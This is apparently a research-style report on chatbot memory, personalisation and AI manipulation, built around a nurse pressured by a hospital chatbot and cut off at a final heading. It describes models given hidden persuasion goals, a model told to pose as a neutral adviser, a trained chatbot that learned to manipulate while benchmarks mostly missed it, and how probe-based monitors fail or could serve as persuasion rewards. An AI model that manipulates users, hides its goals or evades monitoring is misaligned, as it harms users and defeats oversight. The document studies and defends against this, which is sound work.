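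A temporary chat no longer guarantees that ChatGPT starts without information about the user. In 2024, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* said that these chats "won't use memory". Since August 2026, users have had to choose between a personalised and an unpersonalised version before their first message, and they can't switch afterwards. Zahn (2026) found the choice on a free account in Germany, although the release notes mentioned only paid plans. A user who remembers the old rule could assume that ChatGPT has no access to saved personal information, such as a note about a divorce, when it does.

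Users of a chatbot without memories have to explain everything again each time. The answers are not necessarily worse, since people in the earlier comparison slightly preferred those written without memories.

### Notes sorted under headings

Once a chatbot has notes about a user, software can still influence which of them affect a reply. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a model sort the notes, without changing them, under eleven headings such as health, finance and employment before adding them to the prompt. In another version, the sorting model could also create its own headings, such as "family".

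The researchers tested seven models on the difficult cases in *PersistBench*. The table shows average failure rates.

| How the notes reach the model | Irrelevant fact intruded | Missed a helpful fact |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56% | 23% |
| Fixed headings | about 51% | 24% |
| Flexible headings | about 47% | 21% |
| Only notes similar to the question | 24% | 71% |

Searching for similar notes prevented intrusions but again reduced useful recall. Headings leave every note available and help the model identify which ones belong together. The gain was smaller, about 9 points with flexible headings, but useful recall did not fall. Each case had at most about 16 notes, and sorting may be harder for someone with hundreds. Some notes, such as one about debt caused by a divorce, also fit several headings.

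Sorting barely affected sycophancy, with the models deferring to the user's stored beliefs in about 95% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the plain list. It would probably do little against deliberate persuasion either, because a persuader who wants to fill shifts would look first under "employment", which is where the nurse's fear of failing in a new job belongs.

### What each switch stops

A company can collect data, store it, use it in replies and use it to choose advertisements. Few settings stop all four.

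| Setting | Collection | Storage | Use in replies | Use in advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: memory off | Continues | Past chats stay | Stops, except for rare safety uses | Past chats no longer count, but other ad data can |
| ChatGPT: unpersonalised temporary chat | Continues | No memories; a copy may remain for 30 days | Memories do not count | Unclear |
| ChatGPT: ad personalisation off | Continues | Continues | Continues | Only the current chat counts |
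| Meta: "Activity from other businesses" off | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops |

Until 2026, Meta offered a second setting for activity reported by other businesses, which let people disconnect that activity from their accounts. Meta announced in June that it would withdraw this setting because the two were similar, and eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) reported in late July that the change had begun.

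However, if the nurse bought sleeping tablets online, the old setting could separate the record of the purchase from the nurse's account. The remaining setting only stops Meta from using the record for personalisation, and Gangwar reads Meta's policy as allowing the company to train its AI on such records.

Advertisements in ChatGPT appear only on the Free and Go plans, so users can avoid them by paying for a higher plan. OpenAI tells advertisers that its system considers the current conversation, the advertisement's text and landing page, and hints from the advertiser. If the user has ad personalisation on, it also considers some of their other activity in ChatGPT. A separate switch controls whether the system uses past conversations to choose advertisements. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that this switch was greyed out on an account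 with memory turned off.

OpenAI still chooses advertisements to fit the current chat when personalisation is off. A user who has turned off every ad control and asks how to pay off a debt could therefore still see a loan advertisement below the answer.

Settings also vary by region. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. This may be why Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported in August 2026 that memories did not yet affect advertisements, although OpenAI had been using them to personalise advertisements for some users since February.

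Claude's main control works by topic instead, and Google's depends on which apps the user connects.

To make ChatGPT forget the divorce, the nurse has to delete the saved memory and the original chat, then check the memory summary, uploaded files and connected apps. Choosing "Don't mention this again" does not delete the source. Turning memory off does not delete old chats either, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

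### Showing users what shaped a reply

The "Sources" list under a ChatGPT reply lets the nurse open the past chat, file or email behind it, delete a memory, or mark a source as irrelevant. This helps when a source is wrong or out of place, but the list doesn't show how ChatGPT used it. An entry about the nurse's fear of failure would look the same whether ChatGPT used that fear to reassure the nurse or to pressure them.

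The nurse could learn more by asking about Saturday again in an unpersonalised temporary chat and comparing the answers. If only the personalised answer recommends the shift, the memories may be responsible. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single comparison proves little and several would be more informative.

A model can also form a picture of the user that no saved note records. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a prototype that displays part of this picture beside the chat. They used a version of Llama 2, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. While the model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status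 from these numbers. In simplified form, the estimate for one attribute, such as having a high income, is

$$P(\text{high income}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers inside the model, and $w$ and $b$ are values that the probe learned from conversations with labelled users. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the display shows the wrong income, the user can correct it. The software then changes the model's activity to

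$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The model continues as though it were talking to someone richer or, if $\alpha$ is negative, poorer. The nurse could use this to check whether advice about Saturday changes with the income that the model assumes.

Nineteen people tried the prototype, and many valued seeing what the model had assumed about them. But a probe can find information that has little effect on the reply. A display of four attributes also would not show how susceptible the user is to guilt. And because the display describes the user, not the persuader's aims, it would not reveal a hidden instruction to fill shifts. The nurse can't add such a display to ChatGPT, because only OpenAI can access the model's internal activity.

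### Warnings about tailored advertisements

Laws often rely on disclosure, which assumes that people resist tailored messages better when they know about the tailoring. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested this with real political advertisements from Facebook in Britain. The participants had scored especially high or low on openness to experience. A language model had rated the advertisements for their appeal to more open and less open people.

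Each person read the text of 15 advertisements and rated how persuasive each one was. Ten matched the person's personality and five did not. A pop-up covered five of the matching ones until the person closed it. In the later studies, the pop-up warned that the advertisement seemed to be in "a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. The table shows the average ratings on a five-point scale.

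| Study | People | Not matched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| 2a | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| 2b | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Matching added about 0.18 points on average, and the warning reduced that by about 0.04. This reduction was statistically significant only in the last of the three studies. Carrella and colleagues call the warning's effect practically zero in all three, but they count any effect smaller than 0.126 points, about 70% of the benefit of matching, as zero. The warnings clearly did not cancel that benefit, though they may have reduced it a little.

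Some people may even have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Participants also knew that the researchers had used their survey answers to match the advertisements to them, which may have seemed more acceptable than covert profiling. A warning that a company had secretly studied their posts might have had more effect.

The studies measured ratings rather than changes of opinion, and the two can differ. They may have differed when people learned that a chatbot was reading their heart rate. Unlike a printed advertisement, a chatbot can also respond to a user's suspicion.

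Software can warn users that a message is tailored to their personality only if it has a profile of that personality. An alternative is to help people spot the tailoring themselves. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that people recognised targeted advertisements better after learning about their own personality. But as Carrella and colleagues point out, the study did not test whether learning this made the advertisements less persuasive.

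### Training people to resist

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tried teaching people how chatbots work before they met a persuasive one. In their exercise, LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes, players act as a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate model answers, and choose between replies according to a reward model. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals or personal details to persuade.

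The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults either to play LLMimic or to watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots, which ran on GPT-4o and adapted their messages to the person's demographics. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, for no particular cause. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". The table shows how many people paid or chose the promoted hotel.

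| Chatbot's aim | After the video | After LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to charity | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no stated cause | 32% | 26% |
| Promoted hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three combined | 59% | 48% |

After adjusting for differences such as experience with AI, the researchers found that LLMimic lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The combined share of people who were persuaded fell by less, from 59% to 48%, or about a fifth. The 42% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 65% lower odds.

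The exercise seems to have made people less responsive to legitimate requests too. Donations to a real charity fell by about 7 percentage points, and payments to the chatbot that had no cause fell by 6. None of the three reductions was individually statistically significant, so the experiment can't show whether people resisted one kind of request more than another. If the effect is as general as it looks, a nurse who had played LLMimic might be more likely to refuse the hospital's shifts, but also to ignore good advice to rest.

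The largest fall was for the hotel, which Fan, Ge and colleagues class as ethical persuasion. That label is debatable, because when they had GPT-4o identify the hotel chatbot's techniques, the most common were biased information and appeals to scarcity. Some of the people who chose another hotel may have been right to resist.

The amounts people gave are weak evidence that LLMimic players showed better judgement. Among those who paid, LLMimic players gave more to the charity than the video group ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid that chatbot, and everyone knew they would not be giving real money.

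It is also unclear why the exercise worked. Players rated their own knowledge of AI more highly afterwards, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. The researchers tested people straight after the exercise, so the resistance might have faded later.

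## Testing, training and monitoring models against manipulation

Deleting memories or learning how chatbots work may protect the nurse a little, but neither changes the model. The company that builds the model can test it before release, train it differently and check its replies once people are using it. Developers measure both propensity (how often a model uses manipulative tactics) and efficacy (how much people change after talking to it). A model can score high on one and low on the other.

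### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies, covering public policy, investing and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of this group, Gemini's instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, the instructions mentioned no such tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

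People could then donate some of their real bonus money to a campaign group, stake it on their investment strategy, or trade it for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
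| Policy | Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investing | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investing | Strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investing | Staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health | Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

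The switching figures cover people who started on the opposite side. The strengthening figures cover people who started neutral or in agreement, and count anyone who moved at least halfway to full agreement.

The cards were also one-sided, so the table shows how much more persuasive Gemini was than a static message, not its whole effect. This matters most for investing, where Gemini looks strongest partly because the cards did so little to strengthen people's views. The health cards were made to look like reviews from a focus group and were much more persuasive. People also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training on health topics.

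Gemini changed people's spending less than it changed their opinions. Only the increase for investing was statistically significant, and that figure may include people who rejected Gemini's advice, because participants bet their bonus on whatever strategy they had chosen.

Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a model only on Americans therefore can't assume the results hold elsewhere.

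### Why more tactics did not bring more success

In the policy studies, a language model checked each of Gemini's replies for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. Across policy, investing and health, the instruction to manipulate made a significant difference to three of the twelve outcomes, all in investing or health, where the researchers did not count tactics.

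Appeals to fear or guilt may backfire. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini used them, and more likely to be persuaded where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting. Ordinary arguments may also account for most of the persuasion, as they seem to have in the large British experiment.

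The counts of tactics are also uncertain. The model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a harder set. On a small sample of the harder cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less.

Training a model to avoid the eight tactics could reduce process harm, but these results suggest that the model could still be persuasive. Gemini was about as persuasive on policy when it used the tactics in less than a third as many replies. A hospital could probably still use a chatbot trained this way to steer its nurses. Training can also lead a model to manipulate people in ways that a checker misses, as it did with Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot.

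None of the nine studies varied the information Gemini had about the person, so the results don't show whether access to a person's real history would make the model more manipulative or more successful. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised techniques to future research.

### Tests that cost less

Few developers can recruit 10,000 people for every new version of a model. A fixed benchmark is much cheaper, because it sends every model the same prepared prompts and scores the answers. The benchmarks that Akbulut and colleagues list include DarkBench, which tests for sycophancy and tricks that keep users talking, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. These tests help compare models, but they can't show whether anyone would be persuaded.

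Benchmarks can also miss a model that manipulates only certain people, and they mostly missed the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained. A benchmark is more likely to catch such a model if it uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user shows a sign of vulnerability, as Jiang and colleagues did.

Another kind of test compares a model's influence with influence that most people accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as the standard. A random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and gives its opinions before and after. The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people each talk to one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals and the rest talked about travel.

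Opinions tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot discussions as they had in the polls, but not after the travel conversations. However, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the chatbots left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy is the reason, but they did not test this.

The models in this study were discussion partners with no instruction to persuade, so the results can't be applied to a chatbot with a hidden goal. A model could also shift people's views in the same direction as a poll by frightening them. And the method only works where there is a poll to compare with, and there are polls on tax reform but not on whether a particular nurse should work on Saturday.

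### How simulated people can mislead

Simulated users let a developer test long conversations without recruiting anyone. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, checked how well simulated users substitute for real people. The researchers tried to promote environmentally friendly behaviour with a fixed text, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot that first asked about the person's age, hobbies and views. The participants were American adults, simulated copies with those adults' traits, and invented characters. The abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, but three groups of 1,200 make 3,600, and the analysis included only 1,129 real people.

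The table gives examples of the average changes, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Real people | Simulated copies | Invented characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policies | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The last row is the most revealing because a short conversation can't change how much plastic someone has already used. Real people's answers hardly changed, but the simulated participants changed theirs, perhaps because the underlying model tends to give answers that sound virtuous.

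Simulated people may also be a poor guide to which approach works best. In a comparison of only four persuasion strategies, the ones with the largest effect on simulated people's reported behaviour had the smallest effect on real people's. The researchers had chosen the four partly on the basis of 15,000 earlier simulations, and had dropped a strategy based on scientific information. In the British experiment with real people, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best.

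Models also behave differently with simulated users. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced real participants with simulated ones, the share of Gemini's replies that contained a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was not. Simulations can still help a developer find manipulative replies cheaply, but they are a poor way to estimate how often such replies occur in real use or how many people those replies persuade.

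### A test with three histories

To find out whether personal data makes a chatbot more dangerous, researchers could extend the phone-contract experiment described earlier. Every participant would talk to the same model, with the same hidden instruction to recommend a slightly worse contract. For each one, the researchers would randomly give the model no history, the participant's own history, or the history of another participant who had agreed to share it.

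If $A$ is the share of people in each group who choose the worse contract, then

$$A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{none}} = (A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}) + (A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

The left side is the total effect of adding the person's history. The difference between own and other is the effect of having facts about the right person. The difference between other and none is the effect of everything else a history changes, such as a longer prompt or a more familiar tone.

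Suppose 30% of people choose the worse contract when the model has no history, 28% when it has someone else's and 36% when it has their own. Giving the model the right history raises the share by 6 points, because true facts about the person raise it by 8 and having any history at all lowers it by 2. Without the group where the model has someone else's history, the researchers would see only the 6-point rise and could not tell whether the facts or the familiar tone had caused it.

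Participants could notice that the model has someone else's history, for example if it asks about children they don't have. Researchers could reduce this risk by matching each participant with a person of similar age, job and household, and by telling the model in every group not to mention stored facts outright.

The experiment should also include three groups with the same histories but no hidden instruction, because memory may improve honest advice. If using people's own history leads them to choose better contracts when the model has no sales goal and worse ones when it does, the sales goal is causing the harm, and deleting the history would remove a benefit. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would require about 1,400 people per group, or about 8,400 across six groups, which is fewer than Akbulut and colleagues recruited.

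### What companies have promised

A company can make rules for its customers, for its model and for itself. A rule for customers might forbid a hospital from using the chatbot to manipulate staff, and a rule for the model might require it to refuse if the hospital tries. Neither rule prevents the company itself from designing the chatbot to keep a nurse talking or to sell the nurse a loan.

#### Google's threshold

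In September 2025, Google's AI laboratory added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tracks (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

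If a model reached it, Google would have to develop safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring or action against abusive accounts. It would also have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval before releasing the model publicly. When judging that risk, Google can consider whether a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

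The nurse's case falls well below this threshold, because one hospital filling its shifts is not harm on a severe scale. Google has a lower threshold, for significant but not severe harm, for biological and similar weapons, but not for manipulation. The manipulation threshold concerns misuse by outsiders, so it would not apply if Google tuned its own chatbot to hold users' attention. Google has other policies for lesser risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

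#### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

In April 2025 OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google's document. The company said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The change replaced a capability threshold with rules of conduct, which can cover everyday manipulation but do not require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is.

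OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces five core values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how the model should use memories to understand what someone wants.

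Under these rules, businesses direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the limits that OpenAI and the business set. The hospital could therefore legitimately have the chatbot mention vacant shifts, but it is difficult to say when mentioning them becomes pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with difficult cases.

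Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits Claude to influence people through evidence and sound argument, but rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for their users, but may not turn it against those users' basic interests. This covers the nurse's case fairly directly. Like the Model Spec, though, the constitution describes how the company wants its model to behave, and testing is needed to find out whether the model behaves that way.

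### Reading persuasion from inside a model

A company can also monitor conversations after releasing a model. The most direct method is to have a second model classify each reply, as Akbulut and colleagues did. This is expensive for millions of chats, especially if the second model rereads the whole conversation after every message.

Linear probes, like those in the dashboard prototype described earlier, need much less computation because they use numbers the model has already computed. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to estimate whether the listener had been persuaded, what the listener's personality was, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. They used a small version of Llama and only about 100 invented conversations for each category.

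They then tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. In one failed attempt, the probe's estimate of the chance of persuasion fell sharply when the listener refused. It rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes, which the probe seems to have misclassified as agreement. The probe was most accurate around the middle of these conversations, where people usually made up their minds. In conversations between two models, the decision came in the last turn or two, so a monitor developed on simulated chats might focus on the wrong part of a real conversation.

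The personality probes gave mixed results, and none of the methods tested was best for every trait. The success rates should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra failed conversations to balance the data.

These probes detect persuasion, which is often harmless. Someone who donates after an honest appeal looks much like someone who donates after a dishonest one. To detect manipulation, a monitor would also have to determine whether the claims were true, what hidden goal the chatbot had, and whether it was exploiting a weakness.

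A persuader could also use such a probe to train a model. Its estimate after each turn of whether the nurse is giving in could serve as a reward, much like the belief score that Liu and colleagues took from a simulated listener. Jaipersaud and colleagues acknowledge that links between personality and persuasion strategy could help someone target particular kinds of people.

### Protecting private chats means inspecting them

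A monitor may be able to detect guilt appeals from the chatbot's reply alone. But to determine whether the chatbot used guilt because of the nurse's divorce, it also needs the stored note about the divorce. Protecting the nurse from personalised manipulation therefore requires processing what the nurse wrote, so the most useful monitor also intrudes most on the nurse's privacy.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 900 manipulative ones and 9,990 harmless ones. If employees read every flagged conversation, more than nine in ten would be harmless private conversations.

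A company could limit the intrusion by running the monitor automatically and storing only a score. Probes suit this well because they don't need a separate copy of the text. When the score is high, the software could block the reply or warn the nurse, and a person would read the chat only if the nurse agreed. But a company that keeps no text will find it hard to investigate complaints or correct a faulty monitor.

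Some manipulation can be detected only by comparing many conversations. If a hospital's chatbot recommended extra shifts to 80% of nurses who mentioned debt and 50% of those who didn't, each recommendation might look reasonable on its own. The difference would be visible only in totals for the whole hospital, which a company could calculate without anyone reading individual chats. The gap would help investigators decide where to look, but it would not prove manipulation, since nurses in debt have more reason to want the work.

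Outsiders can find some problems by posing as users, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, or by asking people to donate their chat histories, as Dash and colleagues did. Outside testing matters most when the company profits from the manipulation, because the company also controls the monitor. But neither method gives outsiders the chatbot's hidden instructions, and a test account with no history would not trigger manipulation that depends on what a user has confided over years.

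## What the law forbids and requires

The law can hold a company to rules it could otherwise change, and force it to hand over chatbot instructions it could otherwise keep secret. The nurse in Lachman's example could live in any country, so suppose first that the hospital is in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans manipulation only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The nurse would probably have a better case under data protection law, because the hospital filled its shifts by using what the nurse had confided about burnout.

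### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act bans manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques, whoever the target is. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting the vulnerabilities of certain groups. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. Fines became possible six months later because, according to the law firm CMS, no authority was responsible for enforcement until then. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

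The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the bans but do not bind the courts. For Article 5(1)(a) to apply, a case must meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | The nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Someone supplies or uses an AI system | Met by the software company and the hospital |
| The system uses a manipulative, deceptive or subliminal technique | Met if the chatbot plays on the nurse's dread of debt, but not if it weighs the pay honestly against the burnout |
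| The technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so changes the decision | Hard to establish, because a nurse who is short of money might have accepted anyway |
| The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for one shift, possible for months of them |

#### Technique

The European Commission's guidelines list "personalised manipulation" as a banned technique, in which a system tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, or exploits their vulnerabilities, to the point of significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention models that learn to manipulate people to get better feedback, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did. A provider is not liable for incidental manipulation if it took appropriate precautions. How thorough those precautions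 must be is important, because public benchmarks mostly missed that chatbot's harmful advice.

The Commission says lawful persuasion is open about the system's objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people free to weigh it. In one version of their customer service test, Jiang and colleagues told the model to hide its sales goal and write like a neutral adviser. A hospital that gave its chatbot the same instruction would find it hard to argue that the result was lawful persuasion, even if every sentence was true. The Commission also notes that, under EU consumer law, accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

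#### Distortion

Regulators do not have to prove that the technique changed the nurse's decision, only that it was likely to, as in consumer law. They normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but the Commission allows them to consider the particular person when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for the nurse because an appeal to the fear of failing in a new job might not sway most nurses.

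#### Harm

The last condition excludes the most cases. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One tiring Saturday at a reduced rate is a short and reversible harm. Months of extra shifts that end in a relapse into burnout could be significant, and the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time. Harm to other people also counts, such as a patient's injury after an exhausted nurse gave the wrong dose, if the hospital could have foreseen such errors.

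Process harm, as El-Sayed and colleagues call it, is not enough by itself to breach Article 5. If the chatbot used guilt to push the nurse into taking a shift and the money happened to help, it would have manipulated the nurse without breaking Article 5. The Commission also expects the effect on each individual to be significant, so a chatbot that manipulated a million people into wasting €20 each would probably fall outside the ban.

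Health advice can reach the threshold much faster. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a reply in which Gemini 3.6 Flash, instructed to steer the customer towards a particular option, told a waiter who was short of money that "the remaining 6 days of pills are mostly just an expensive precaution". A real customer who believed this could become seriously ill. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after intense conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow blames the chatbot, and the paper treats the case as an almost textbook example of AI manipulation. Even when someone has died, a regulator would still need to show a plausible causal link between the chatbot's technique and the death.

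#### Vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The vulnerability must also result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the Commission, over-indebtedness can qualify, but loneliness and personal grievances cannot, because anyone may experience them. The nurse's unpaid bills might therefore count if the debts were serious enough. The divorce would not, and the burnout would count only if it amounted to a long-term impairment.

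An earlier draft of the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also covered "known or predicted personality traits". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes that draft and objects that the term was undefined. The phrase was later removed, so a chatbot that infers anxiety from someone's posts and exploits it can break only the general ban in Article 5(1)(a).

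The Commission wants regulators to read both bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise finds the threshold high and partly subjective. But the bans also create duties that apply before any harm occurs. A company that supplies a general-purpose chatbot should build in safeguards against foreseeable manipulation and prohibit such manipulation in its terms of use, and a hospital that uses the chatbot must not bypass those safeguards.

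Article 5(1)(f) separately bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from bodily signals, except for medical or safety reasons. Wei and colleagues connected a chatbot to heart-rate data in their persuasion experiment, but a hospital could not do the same to sell shifts to the nurse. The ban does not cover inferring emotions from typed text, as the nurse's chatbot would.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

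The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) makes harmful manipulation one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The research centre CSET lists the others as loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025), signatories develop scenarios of how each risk could arise, estimate its likelihood and severity, and reduce it until it is acceptable.

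OpenAI signed the code, which partly makes up for its decision to stop tracking persuasion under its own framework. Google and Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, but the duties in the Act still apply to it. The code covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so a developer could follow it fully without testing whether a hospital can use the model to pressure its nurses.

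### Personal data, guesses and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data, whether or not anyone is persuaded. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the GDPR's fairness rules apply even when a practice falls below the AI Act's high threshold. These rules bar organisations from misleading people about how their data is used, and European regulators interpret them as also barring organisations from exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

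Personal data include guesses about a person as well as facts the person has stated. Using software to evaluate someone's health, finances, interests or behaviour is called *profiling*, and most of the work of building a user profile falls under that term. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026) explain that chatbot memory, unlike information in a trained model, usually sits in ordinary storage that a company can search. This makes the rights to see, correct and delete data easier to apply to chatbot memory. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected, but people have to find the errors first.

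#### Sensitive data

The law protects some categories of personal data more strictly, including health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. Information about burnout or bad sleep counts as health data. Information about divorce or debt is not in these categories, even when it is painful to disclose.

Inferred data can be sensitive too. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that put the names of officials' partners online. It held that a partner's name counts as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that it does not matter whether the information revealed is correct. A system that infers from photos that the nurse has depression may therefore be processing sensitive data even if the inference is wrong. Otherwise, people the system flags by mistake would have less protection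 than those it flags correctly.

#### Consent at work

To use health data, the hospital needs one of the specific justifications in Article 9 of the GDPR. The one for occupational medicine might cover a service that helps staff recover from burnout, but it would hardly cover persuading the same staff to work more. The other obvious option is explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse their employer freely. The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. This restriction could apply here because the nurse described the burnout to get help and the hospital used that information to fill a rota.

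The hospital might be freer to use information about the divorce and the debts, because it could claim a legitimate interest in staffing the ward. It would have to weigh that interest against the nurse's, and secretly appealing to someone's fear of debt would be hard to defend as fair.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. It probably doesn't cover the chatbot's recommendation, since the nurse makes the final decision. It is more likely to cover the software that calculates the reduced rate, if the hospital simply pays whatever the software proposes. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a "significant effect" under this article is broader than "significant harm" under the AI Act.

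### Is a chatbot's reply an advertisement?

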